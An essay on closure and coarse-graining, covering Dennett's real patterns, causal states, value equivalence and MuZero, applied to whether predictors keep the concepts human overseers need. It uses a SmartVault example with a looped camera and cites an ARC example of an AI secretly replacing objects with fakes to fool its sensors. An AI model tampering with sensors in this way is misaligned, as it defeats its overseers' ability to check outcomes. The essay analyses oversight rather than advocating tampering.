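Real predictors have neither, so they have a reason to form high-level categories. Suppose a phone order can vary in forty independent yes-or-no respects, such as the broker's accent or which hand holds the receiver, and none of them affects the price. There are then 2⁴⁰ versions of the order, or about a trillion. A predictor would never see enough examples to learn a separate rule for each version, but if it discovered the category, it could learn a single rule and apply it to versions it had never seen. Dennett argues similarly that small additions to what a system must handle tend to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude, so a finite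 brain needs some compact, reusable way of representing things.

He says nobody can seriously doubt the empirical claim that we can predict people by attributing beliefs to them. He is less sure of the further claim that their brains contain states matching those beliefs one by one, and considers the reasons for it good but not overwhelming. The same caution applies to networks, since a predictor can forecast what brokers do very well without having an internal variable that corresponds neatly to "sell order".

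When computation is limited, a predictor also benefits only from categories that help with its own task. A network that forecasts share prices benefits from treating a phone order and an electronic order as the same thing, but a network that forecasts video of the trading room has to distinguish them, at least for the next few seconds, because the video shows a person talking in one case and typing in the other.

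## When a high-level variable supports predictions of its own

A predictor with limited computation has to group situations together, but most groupings don't help it predict. A category has to do more than reduce detail to be useful. For example, sorting share orders by the broker's shoe size would replace a trillion detailed categories with a few coarse ones, but it wouldn't help anyone forecast a price.

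### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) looks for that merit in compression. He starts with six pictures of 900 dots each, arranged in ten rows of ninety. A program printed the same pattern in all six, with each row alternating ten black dots and ten white ones to form five black bars. It also added random noise to each picture, much more to some than to others.

The simplest way to send someone such a picture is to list every dot, which takes 900 bits. A shorter way is to send the recipe and a list of the exceptions. Dennett holds that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

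*Emergence* (Bedau and Humphreys 2008), an anthology that reprints the essay, gives the noise levels as 1, 10, 25, 25, 33 and 50 per cent. With the most efficient code, the exceptions take about 73 bits at 1 per cent noise, 730 at 25 per cent and 820 at 33 per cent, and the recipe adds some more. At 50 per cent the exceptions take the full 900 bits, and nobody could tell the picture from random dots. So the bars can count as a real pattern even when a quarter or a third of the dots are wrong.

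Dennett sets no maximum error rate. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones relies on the simple bars and expects to be wrong about a third of the time. Brown uses a more complicated rule that captures some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and expects to be wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Both make money at suitable odds. Jones may even make more, because his rule is quicker to apply and lets him place more bets. How much error to accept depends on how dangerous mistakes are and how much calculation is practical.

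John Conway's Game of Life shows how patterns can help with prediction. The simulation runs on a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns or stays off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid, yet some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A *glider* is a group of five cells that regains its shape every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. An *eater* can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself.

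Anyone who knows about gliders in the Game of Life can work out in their head that a glider will move 100 cells in 400 ticks. Using the rule alone, they would have to update every cell 400 times. Stray cells can break a glider, so forecasts at this level hold only "usually" or "provided nothing encroaches". In principle, people could also build a chess-playing computer out of gliders and eaters, on a grid of about 10¹³ cells. Someone who recognised it as a chess player could guess its next move by looking for a good one, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

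Describing the grid in terms of gliders saves computation. Compression alone doesn't explain why this description is useful, because the starting grid and the rule already give a short, exact description of the grid's whole history. A glider's present position is also enough to forecast its later positions, whereas a short description of a single picture need not forecast anything. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that Dennett's notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to explain in what sense beliefs are real. For a predictor, the extra requirement is fairly clear: a good coarse variable should help forecast its own future.

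### A grouping that works and one that fails

Suppose a system moves in steps between three states, a, b and c, with probabilities that depend only on its current state.

| From | to a | to b | to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If we group a with b, the system leaves the group for c with probability 0.2 from either state and returns from c with probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. These two probabilities are a complete set of rules for the coarse description. An observer who sees only "in the group" or "in c" can forecast which of the two comes next as well as an observer who sees the exact state. The states a and b still differ, since a repeats itself half the time and b 70 per cent of the time, but this difference does not affect when the system leaves the group.

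A coarse description of a system has *closure* when we can predict its future from the description alone as accurately as from the system's full detail. Mathematicians call a system with such a description *lumpable* with respect to the grouping of states that defines the description.

Changing the first two rows to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) breaks closure, because the system now leaves the group with probability 0.1 from a and 0.5 from b. The coarse observer's best forecast therefore depends on the past. When the system has just arrived from c, it is three times as likely to be in a as in b, and the chance that it leaves at the next step is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2. If it stays for another step, the chance rises to about 0.26, and after a long stay it approaches 0.3. Even an observer who remembers the whole coarse history predicts worse than one who sees the exact state, by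 about 0.08 bits per step on average.

The second system could be the SmartVault. Let a be "the diamond is in the vault and nobody is near", b "the diamond is in the vault and a thief is at the door", and c "the diamond is gone". The owner's variable, whether the diamond is in the vault, groups a with b. This variable isn't closed, because whether the diamond stays in the vault depends heavily on the thief.

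Closure also rules out arbitrary relabelling. With enough freedom to choose labels, one can describe almost any physical system as performing almost any computation. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) argues that the labels are meaningful only if the system's own dynamics preserve them, so that each coarse state has well-defined successors.

### Three kinds of closure

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) compare closed levels to software in *Software in the natural world*. When a computer runs c = a + b, the result depends on the values of a and b, not on what individual electrons in the transistors are doing. They distinguish three ways a coarse process Z can be self-contained in this sense, relative to the detailed process X it is computed from.

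- *Informational closure* is about forecasting. It holds if I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0, where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. In words, someone who already knows Z's past learns nothing more about its future from the details. In the first three-state system this quantity is zero, and in the second it is about 0.08 bits for the next step alone.
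- *Causal closure* is about what makes a difference. Put detailed histories into the same class if they give the same probabilities for Z's future, then classify Z's own histories in the same way. Z is causally closed if the two sets of classes match one to one. Anyone who wants to steer Z then only has to set Z, and can ignore the details.
- *Computational closure* compares the smallest fully predictive models of the two processes. The states of such a model are causal states, classes of histories that all give the same probabilities for whatever the process does next. Z is computationally closed if its causal states are a coarse-graining of X's. A scientist could then obtain the theory of Z by simplifying the theory of X.

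Forecasting and steering sound like different things, but Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. They also prove that either one implies computational closure, provided that Z depends only on the present state of X and not on its history. (The proviso is needed. In a series of fair coin flips the past is irrelevant, so there is one causal state. A variable that records the last two flips is informationally closed, but it has two causal states, one for each result of the latest flip, and merging states can't turn one into two.)

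Computational closure does not imply informational closure. In one of the paper's counterexamples, a system in state 1 or 3 moves next to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a system in state 2 or 4 moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If states 1 and 2 form one group, states 3 and 4 form another, and the starting state is random, the sequence of groups looks like a run of fair coin tosses. Its smallest model has a single state, which is trivially a simplification of any other model, so the grouping is computationally closed. But an observer who could see the exact state would know the next group with certainty. Computational closure is therefore the weakest of the three kinds, and a predictor needs informational closure to make the best forecasts of Z.

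The word "causal" is also somewhat too strong in some cases that meet the definition. Rosas and colleagues point out that their result guarantees control over Z only if X includes everything relevant. If X is only what a camera records, causal closure gives a best guess about what an intervention would do.

One of their worked systems is the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks one of n molecules at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. Let z be the number of molecules in the first chamber. Then

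- z falls by one with probability qz/n,
- z rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n,
- z stays the same with probability 1 − q.

None of these probabilities depends on which molecules are where, so z is closed in all three senses. With 40 molecules, the number in one of the paper's simulations, the detailed description has 2⁴⁰ states, or about a trillion, and the coarse one has 41. Simulating z alone forecasts z as well as simulating every molecule does, so this is about as strong a case as there is for including a high-level variable in a predictor.

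### Many levels, and some that nobody wants

A system can have many closed levels, and closure doesn't determine which of them a predictor will use. So even if human concepts form a closed level, an overseer can't assume that a good predictor will find them.

Rosas and colleagues give the example of a walker who moves at random through a network of tightly connected communities. Suppose two communities have ten nodes each and three have twenty. All links within communities have the same strength, and all links between communities share a much weaker one. The label of the walker's current community is a closed variable. So is the size of that community, which doesn't distinguish between the two small communities or among the three large ones. A predictor that tracks only size can forecast size well, but an overseer can't use it to find out which community the walker is in.

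*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) shows that such nested levels can come from symmetries in the dynamics. The result applies when the next-state probabilities depend only on the current state and stay the same when some transformation, such as a rotation, acts on both the current state and the next. Grouping together all the states that the transformation turns into one another then gives a closed level. Each smaller group of these symmetries (a subgroup) also gives a closed level. One example is a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that starts from a distorted pattern and settles into a stored one. If it stores several letters in every rotation and mirror image, then "which letter" is closed, and so is "which letter, and whether it is mirror-reversed". A reader would usually pick the first as the natural concept, though nothing in the dynamics favours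 it over the second.

Some informationally closed levels are useless. A part of a system that is pure noise, for example, is closed because no further detail would help predict it. Rosas and colleagues address this by treating levels that share the same smallest model as one level, which makes pure noise equivalent to a constant. This leaves fewer levels to consider but does not rank them.

Parity, the example of a concept that is hard to decode, can also be closed. In rule 150, a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life, each cell's next value is the parity of itself and its two neighbours. If the row is joined into a ring, each cell contributes to the next values of three cells, itself and its two neighbours. Because three is odd, the parity of the whole row never changes, so knowing it once is enough to predict it at every later step. Yet ordinary training is very bad at finding a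 parity over many bits, so even perfect closure doesn't show that a learner will discover the variable or that a probe could read it.

### Over what time, and with how much error?

Whether a grouping is closed can depend on how far ahead one is predicting. In the second three-state system, the chance of being in c one step later is 0.1 from a and 0.5 from b. The chances are 0.27 and 0.51 after two steps, 0.36 and 0.45 after three, and 0.39 and 0.41 after four. An observer who looked only at every fourth step would therefore find the grouping almost closed. But by then the chance from c itself is also 0.39, so knowing the starting state barely helps predict whether the system will be in c.

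A longer time scale helps more when a system mixes quickly inside its groups and moves slowly between them. Suppose only one node in each community has a link to the outside. In a single step, the walker can leave only if it is standing on that node. But if the link is weak, the walker will usually wander through the whole community many times before leaving, so its chance of having left after a thousand steps hardly depends on where it began. The community label is then almost closed over long periods but clearly not over short ones. A predictor trained to forecast the next frame of a video and one trained to forecast next month's events could therefore learn different variables for the same scene.

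Exact closure is also too strict a requirement for most real systems. Rosas and colleagues mention algorithms that search for approximately lumpable groupings, but someone has to decide how good the approximation must be. An example in Dennett's essay shows why that decision matters. Brown and Jones attribute slightly different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella, and over the long run they predict her behaviour about equally well. But Brown predicts that she will take her own life, and Jones doesn't. Whichever of them is wrong can attribute the mistake to the error rate they already expected, just as they would if they had wrongly predicted that she would order steak instead of lobster. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs.

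A reader can reject that conclusion about beliefs and still accept the point about error. A tolerance that averages error over all predictions gives a wrong forecast of a suicide the same weight as a wrong forecast of a dinner order, but an overseer cares more about the suicide. Two coarse descriptions could therefore have the same average error but differ in accuracy on the cases people most need to get right.

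### Human variables that are not closed

Many concepts that people care about fail the test by a wide margin. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that nobody needs to follow every individual to forecast a recession, because coarse variables such as stock prices, unemployment and interest rates support theories that are effective "though imperfect". The theories are imperfect because these variables lack closure. Next year's unemployment rate depends on which firms are close to bankruptcy and what ministers are planning, neither of which can be inferred from this year's rate.

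Whether the diamond is in the vault now is an even poorer guide to whether it will be there later, because that depends almost entirely on who is trying to take it. A predictor that searched for closed variables would therefore split the owner's concept, "in the vault", into "in the vault and safe" and "in the vault with a thief at the door", and would probably divide those further.

Splitting does the owner no harm, however. If the predictor keeps a and b apart, the owner can merge them and recover the original variable exactly. A human concept that isn't closed can therefore be recovered from a finer description that is. Problems arise when the predictor's categories cut across the owner's, or when it merges states the owner wants to tell apart.

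### What a limited learner can afford

Someone who is optimistic about shared concepts can answer that a learner with limited resources will use far fewer closed levels than exist in principle, and that only the ones it uses matter.

Closed levels are rare among all possible groupings. There are five ways to group three states. Two are trivial (everything together or everything apart), and only one of the other three is closed in the first system above. Ten states allow 115,975 groupings, and Rosas and colleagues describe lumpability as the exception rather than the rule. So if one learner finds a useful closed level, a second learner studying the same system has few alternatives to choose from.

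Limited computation narrows the choice further. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* makes this argument with the Game of Life. An observer with unlimited computing power can simulate the rule and does not need the concept of a glider, but a limited observer would do better to learn the different kinds of object and how they behave. Rosas and colleagues give a more practical example, a model of refugees moving between locations. Simulating every person takes more computation as the number of people grows. Under certain conditions, the number of people at each location is closed, so those numbers can be simulated exactly without tracking individuals, and the computation needed depends mainly on the number of locations.

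There is also some experimental support. Rosas trained Hopfield networks of 400 neurons on the letters G, J and R in all their rotations and reflections. The closed levels derived from the symmetries predicted their own values 250 steps later substantially better than random groupings with the same number of categories, though random groupings are a weak baseline. The result shows that closed levels are useful for prediction, but not that a learner would find them unaided, because the experimenter supplied them.

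The optimist's answer seems right for things like gliders and molecule counts, which are closed or nearly so, easy to track and relevant to almost any forecast. It is weaker elsewhere, because how easy a variable is to track depends on the learner. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, notes that the same data can usually be compressed efficiently in several ways, and that the best choice depends on how much detail the learner can do without, how accurate the predictions must be and how much computation they take. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, trace the human habit of lumping events together in space and time to human circumstances, including limited attention, small working memory and coarse goals. A network trained on video has different limits.

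In Dennett's example of two bettors, Jones's simple rule can compete with Brown's more complicated one only because Brown's takes so much work. If both had a fast computer, Brown would win, because the complicated rule makes fewer mistakes and would no longer limit how many bets Brown could place. Dennett uses the same trade-off to defend everyday talk of beliefs against a future neuroscience, which would predict more but require work that few people would want to do. This defence gets weaker as computation gets faster. A more capable predictor gains less from using a concept that is simple enough for humans but only roughly closed.

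A variable's relevance to the task matters as much as the resources it requires, and closure can let a predictor discard information the overseer needs. In the first three-state system, where the grouping was perfectly closed, a could represent a patient who has agreed to stay in hospital, b a patient whom the staff have pressured into staying, and c a patient who has gone home. A predictor that only has to forecast how many beds will be occupied can merge a and b without losing accuracy. The merged variable is exact and closed and requires few resources, but it omits whether the patient consented.

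## What an optimal predictor keeps and what it merges

The hospital predictor could merge "agreed to stay" with "pressured into staying" because the difference never affected how many beds were occupied. This is an example of a general rule from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how much of its past a process depends on. An optimal predictor that uses as little memory as possible treats two histories as the same whenever they give the same probabilities for everything it has to predict.

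### A lamp on a three-second cycle

Suppose a lamp repeats a three-second cycle. It stays dark for two seconds, and in the third it flashes with probability one half. Anyone who has seen it flash knows where it is in the cycle. The lamp has countless possible histories, because each past cycle may or may not have ended in a flash, but to predict its future an observer only needs to know whether the next possible flash is one, two or three seconds away.

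Those three possibilities are the lamp's causal states. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if

P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future of any length.

(Someone who hasn't yet seen a flash is in a further state of partial knowledge. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls such states transient, because an observer passes through them while finding their place and never returns.)

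The three states are equally common, so storing the current one takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. A predictor that also stored the time of the last flash would use more memory without forecasting any better.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that this holds in general. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. No summary of the past can predict better than the full past, because the summary is a function of it.
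2. Causal states predict as well as the full past, because all the histories in a state give the same forecast.
3. Any other summary that predicts equally well must keep different causal states apart, because mixing them costs accuracy. Suppose a summary mixed "one second away" with "two seconds away". Its best forecast for the next second would be a flash with probability 1/4, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Keeping them apart leaves one bit half the time and none the other half, or 0.5 bits on average.

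A summary that predicts equally well may therefore divide causal states further, but it can't group histories from different causal states together. Of all such summaries, the causal states need the least memory. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) describes the machine made up of the causal states and the transitions between them as a system's unique optimal predictor of minimal size.

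This gives a test for whether every optimal predictor must keep a human concept C. If the causal state determines C, so does the internal state of every optimal predictor. If two histories in the same causal state differ in C, the smallest optimal predictor loses C. A larger one might keep C, but this would not improve its forecasts. For example, "the lamp flashed a minute ago" is clear to a person, but no future observation depends on it.

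*An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* points out that states which predict this well support the best forecasting strategy under any reasonable loss function (a rule for scoring mistakes). The result applies to forecasts of the observations, so it doesn't cover an overseer who cares about something else, such as whether the lamp flashed a minute ago or whether a diamond is real.

### The next observation or all of them

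Whether two histories have "the same future" depends on how far ahead one looks. Shalizi and Crutchfield describe causal states as the end of a series of groupings, which sort histories first by the probabilities for the next observation, then by those for the next two, and so on. For the lamp, the first grouping has only two classes. It merges "two seconds away" and "three seconds away" because the next second is dark in both, and the second grouping separates them.

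Developers usually train language models to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word. Whether these models need more than the coarsest grouping depends on how the network gets its information at the following step. A network that carries forward a fixed-size summary and never sees the earlier input again needs the full causal state. With only two classes for the lamp, it couldn't tell after a dark second whether a flash was now possible.

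Because a transformer has access to earlier tokens, it could in principle compute only what the next token requires and recompute everything else later. But computations at later positions also use activations from earlier ones, so training somewhat favors computing things in advance. Next-token training may therefore produce long-range concepts, but without any guarantee that a particular position or layer will hold them.

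### The looped recording

Suppose a thief breaks into the SmartVault and feeds the camera a recording of the diamond on its pedestal. In half of these break-ins the thief steals the diamond, and in the other half the vault's defences stop the theft. The predictor's inputs, which are the earlier footage and the planned actions, show which outcome will happen.

If the recording plays forever, it has the same effect as the photograph over the lens. "Diamond present" and "diamond stolen" then belong to the same causal state, so a predictor can merge them without losing any accuracy, however far ahead it forecasts.

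Now suppose the recording fails with probability 0.01 each day, after which the camera shows the real room. Assume that the live view of the diamond looks exactly like the recording. Tomorrow's footage will then show an empty pedestal with probability 0.01 if the diamond is gone and 0 if it is there. A predictor that doesn't track the diamond has to use the average, 0.005. Writing H(p) for the uncertainty about an event of probability p,

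- without knowing the diamond's fate, the uncertainty is H(0.005) ≈ 0.0454 bits;
- knowing it, the uncertainty is ½H(0) + ½H(0.01) ≈ 0.0404 bits.

Knowing whether the diamond is there therefore improves the next day's forecast by about 0.005 bits. (If the live view looked slightly different from the recording, the improvement would be 0.01 bits.)

An exactly optimal predictor still keeps the two cases apart, because any difference in future probabilities, however small, separates causal states. A predictor short of capacity can use the space better. Storing the diamond's fate takes one bit. If the predictor used that bit to store whether a timer will switch off the lights tomorrow, with both outcomes equally likely and easy to tell apart on camera, it would gain a full bit of predictive information, about 200 times as much as it gains from the diamond's fate. The diamond's fate also helps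 only in videos that contain a looped recording. If one video in a thousand does, the average gain from storing it falls to about five millionths of a bit per day.

The gain grows with the length of the forecast. Knowing the diamond's fate improves a 30-day forecast by about 0.14 bits in total and a year-long forecast by about 0.91, because the recording will almost certainly have failed within a year. So training on clips that end the day after the break-in creates almost no incentive to track the diamond, while training on year-long clips creates a fairly good one.

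This example helps to test the argument from Christiano and colleagues that accurate forecasts require the predictor to register the tampering. After the break-in, that holds only if something visible might still happen in the room, such as a cleaner walking in. (If nothing ever did, a looped camera and an honest one pointed at a diamond would give the same footage, and the smallest predictor would merge those too.)

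The argument is weaker for the diamond itself. Christiano and colleagues also consider a predictor that predicts a diamond on camera because the plan replaces the real one with a convincing fake. They think it "very likely" that this predictor understands that the diamond is not in the room. But if the fake looks right forever, accurate forecasting doesn't require that understanding.

Their view is better read as a reasonable guess about how actual networks work. A network has to track where objects go to forecast ordinary footage, and it may keep doing so when someone has looped the camera feed, because learning to stop would take extra machinery. But the owner would then be relying on behavior the network learned from other videos, in the very cases where the training score doesn't measure it.

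### Futures that depend on actions

The SmartVault's predictor has to forecast footage for many candidate plans, so it may need to distinguish histories that it could otherwise merge. Suppose one plan switches on a second camera that the thief hasn't touched. Under that plan, "diamond present" and "diamond stolen" lead to different footage, even if the first camera shows looped footage forever. A predictor that has to be right about every possible plan must therefore distinguish the two.

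A predictor that only has to be right about the plans somebody actually carries out may need fewer states than one that covers every possible plan. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) show how large the difference can be in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. In their example, the environment contains a hidden bit. At each step, an agent either resets the bit to the result of a fair coin flip or holds it fixed, and then gets a noisy reading of it. If the agent keeps holding the bit, each new reading adds evidence and shifts the odds a little, so a model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many causal states.

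Baltieri and colleagues then connect this environment to a simple controller that never holds more than twice before resetting. The combined process has only five causal states, because long runs of evidence never occur. A predictor trained on recordings of this controller could be optimal with those five states and still have no basis for predicting what a long run of holds would reveal.

The same could happen in the vault. If nobody in the training data ever switched on a second camera after a break-in, the predictor could discard what happened to the diamond without lowering its training score. It could then give only probabilities for what the second camera would show.

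Including more actions doesn't always help, either. A post by the Alignment Research Center describes some kinds of tampering that no possible sensor would reveal. In its example, an AI system secretly builds tiny machines that take apart the objects in a room and replace them with fakes. If the machines were sophisticated enough, they could reproduce the result of almost any experiment a person tried, so almost no plan would distinguish the real object from the fake.

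### Models that only predict reward

Some systems learn a world model only to choose good actions, and they may not need to predict observations at all. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) argues that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a model with limited capacity should use that capacity for whatever planning requires.

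A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function v assigns a number to each state, such as the total reward to expect from there. One step of planning computes

T_π v(s) = the average of r + γv(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the average is over the policy's actions and the model's possible next states. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if they give the same T_π v in every state for every policy and function in the set.

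A value-equivalent model only has to get the average value right, so it can be badly wrong about what happens next. If two states are worth the same, it can predict one of them with certainty when the other always occurs. It can also replace a state worth 5 with a coin flip between states worth 0 and 10.

The freedom can be very large. With 100 states, a model has 100 next-state probabilities for each state and action, and 99 of them are free because they must add up to one. Getting a value function right for every action puts one equation on each set of probabilities, so a model that only has to get three value functions right generally keeps 96 of the 99 degrees of freedom. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions shrinks the set of acceptable models until only the true one remains.

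They also tested the idea on small tasks, such as moving through four connected rooms. They limited the models' capacity and compared value-equivalent training with ordinary training to predict the next state. Value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially under the tightest limits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a value-equivalent model as a misspecification suited to the task, because it is correct about value even when it is wrong about the full range of observations.

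MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is the best-known system of this type. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to predict, for each imagined sequence of moves, the reward, the value of the position and the move its search would favour. The program turns the board or screen into a hidden state and updates that state for each imagined move. Training does not require the hidden state to match the real position or to contain enough information to redraw it. MuZero matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had.

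Although MuZero's original training is reward-only, its hidden states can be made readable without weakening its play, at least in Go and Gomoku. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) describes versions trained together with a decoder, a network that reconstructs the board or screen from the hidden state. These versions played slightly better than the originals in Go, by about 89 rating points, and in Gomoku, by about 49. The results for Atari games were mixed.

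MuZero's value predictions are also less general than the theory might suggest. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. It then used each agent's model to evaluate various policies, and the predictions became less accurate the more a policy differed from those that had collected the training data. MuZero still works because its search favours familiar moves, where the model is more accurate. But the model is least reliable for judging unfamiliar plans, when an overseer may need it most.

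Whether a reward-only model is worse for an overseer than a model that predicts everything on camera depends largely on the task. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that models of this kind can disregard whatever is unrelated to the task. If the SmartVault's reward depended on the real diamond, a value-equivalent model would have to track the diamond even if the camera feed were permanently looped, and it could ignore the wallpaper. If the reward depends on how good the footage looks, the model can merge the case where the diamond is there with the case where a loop hides its absence, and it can also drop many visible details. However, the owner can't base the reward on the real diamond when only the footage shows whether it is there.

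### The smallest model and a smaller one

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, study merging for a different purpose: simplifying simulated worlds in which people could test an AI agent before releasing it. An accurate simulation can require a great deal of computation, so they ask how far a tester can simplify one without the agent being able to tell the difference. Only the *interface* matters to the agent: the actions it can take, the outcomes it can observe, and the probabilities that connect them.

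Their main tool for simplifying a model is *bisimulation*, which resembles lumpability but allows for actions and outcomes. It merges two states if, for every action,

- they give the same probabilities for the next outcome, and
- they give the same probabilities of moving into each of the merged groups.

In one example from Rosas and colleagues, a robot can move the top card of a deck to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. A deck of 13 cards has 13!, or about 6.2 billion, possible orders. They say the robot can replace these with a count of the red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² states.

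That count is enough to forecast the next colour on the first pass through the deck. After that, the cards repeat in the same order unless the robot shuffles, so forecasting all later colours also requires the order in which the colours appeared. A model that stores this order still needs at most 16,383 states, a tiny fraction of 6.2 billion. Both models merge the ace of spades with every other black card, so a person could not use either one to find out whether the ace is on top.

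The paper's central theorem is about *predictive* models, meaning models whose current state contains no information about future outcomes beyond what past actions and outcomes provide. The full order of the deck is not predictive, because it determines the colours of cards the robot hasn't seen. The robot's record of colours is predictive, and so are its beliefs about the order of the deck, if it updates them correctly. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging all the bisimilar states of any predictive model produces the same minimal model, which they call the ε-transducer. Its states are the causal states of a process with actions.

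Two optimal predictors might therefore begin with different accounts of what lies behind the interface, one modelling cards and the other coloured balls on a conveyor belt. After merging, they distinguish exactly the same histories. The theorem does not specify how either one encodes these distinctions, so a reader that works on one may fail on the other.

Rosas and colleagues also show that a model can sometimes have fewer states than the ε-transducer if it can use negative "probabilities". For example, suppose an operator can put a sealed box in any of four settings. Button A lights a lamp in settings 2 and 3, and button B lights it in settings 2 and 4. Pressing either button returns the box to setting 1. No two settings behave alike, so bisimulation can't merge any of them.

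However, setting 4 behaves like setting 1 plus setting 2 minus setting 3. A model can therefore keep weights for only the first three settings and represent setting 4 as (1, 1, −1). To predict the effect of button A, it adds the weights of settings 2 and 3, gets 1 − 1 = 0, and predicts that the lamp stays dark. For button B, it takes the weight of setting 2, which is 1, and predicts that the lamp lights. Both predictions are correct, and the weights still add up to one.

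These numbers are called quasi-probabilities. An ordinary probability measures how likely the box is to be in a given setting, but a value of minus one can't be interpreted that way. A tester can still calculate the probability of any sequence of outcomes, but can't run the model as a simulation that moves from one definite state to the next. Rosas and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability, in which the most compact models are the hardest to interpret.

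The two ways of saving memory correspond to the two worries about overseers and predictors. When bisimulation merges the ace of spades with the other black cards, it discards the information that distinguishes them. The box's model encodes setting 4 as (1, 1, −1), so anyone who knows the code can recover the setting, but no single number in the model represents what a person would ask about.

A tester who wants to find out what led to a bad outcome may need another model that can run backwards. Rosas and colleagues prove that a model can do this only if the next state and the latest action give as much information about the previous state as the next state and all the actions do. The deck of cards fails this condition when the robot can shuffle, but would meet it if the robot could only move cards between the top and bottom. Rosas and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a model according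 to its purpose, since no single model is best for running tests efficiently, studying what an agent could learn and tracing the causes of a failure.

All these results concern models that a tester builds deliberately. Applying them to the representations inside a trained predictor is an inference, though Rosas and colleagues somewhat encourage it. They argue that the beliefs of any optimal predictive agent must eventually refine into the ε-transducer, which they connect to structures that other researchers have found in transformers.

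Real training differs from the theory in two ways, with opposite effects. The theorems assume exact prediction, but a network with limited capacity may merge histories whose futures differ slightly, as with the failing loop. Training also rewards accuracy much more directly than it rewards having few states, so a network may keep many distinctions that the smallest optimal predictor would drop, and the theory doesn't predict which ones.

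## Which variables trained networks turn out to use

Researchers have to examine a trained network itself to find out which variables it tracks. Planetary motion is a good place to start because physicists have known the right variables for three centuries.

### Planetary orbits

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His ellipses predicted orbits very well, but only orbits. Isaac Newton later derived them from a force between any two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r,

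F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

and the same law also explained tides and falling objects.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's force. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets, and turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets didn't move.

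They then fine-tuned the transformer, training it further on the new task of predicting the force on each planet in our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the recorded points and had it predict the force at the others. Its predictions were poor. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and copied the answer from the most similar known cases, predicted the forces well.

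In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that reproduced the predicted forces. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to the simple method's predictions.

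I would not read these formulas as laws that the network follows. The search returns a formula even when no simple law fits the predictions, and in that case which formula it returns will depend on the sample.

 

Planetary mass complicates the larger test. Heavy and light planets follow nearly the same path around a sun, so an orbit contains almost no information about the planet's mass, and no predictor could calculate the size of the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues compensated by including two known forces from each test system in the training data, though the simple method still had the advantage of being given the masses. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces for each planet to remove the effect of its mass. The transformer did badly there too, so the missing masses can't fully explain its poor performance.

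### A test of how networks extrapolate

Force is only one quantity that depends on the physical state. Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe tests more generally whether a network extrapolates from a proposed set of states. A learner with few examples has to guess the rest, and its guesses show which situations it treats as alike.

1. Invent a task by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1.
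2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 input sequences with these labels.
3. Record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 invented tasks, and compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

Let φ(x) be the state that a sequence x leads to, and m(x) the fine-tuned network's prediction for it. The probe has two scores:

- *respecting states*: how often m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′);
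- *distinguishing states*: how often m(x) ≠ m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

Vafa and colleagues score how well a network respects states and how well it distinguishes them, rescaling both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are necessary because a network that always outputs 1 respects states perfectly but never distinguishes them.

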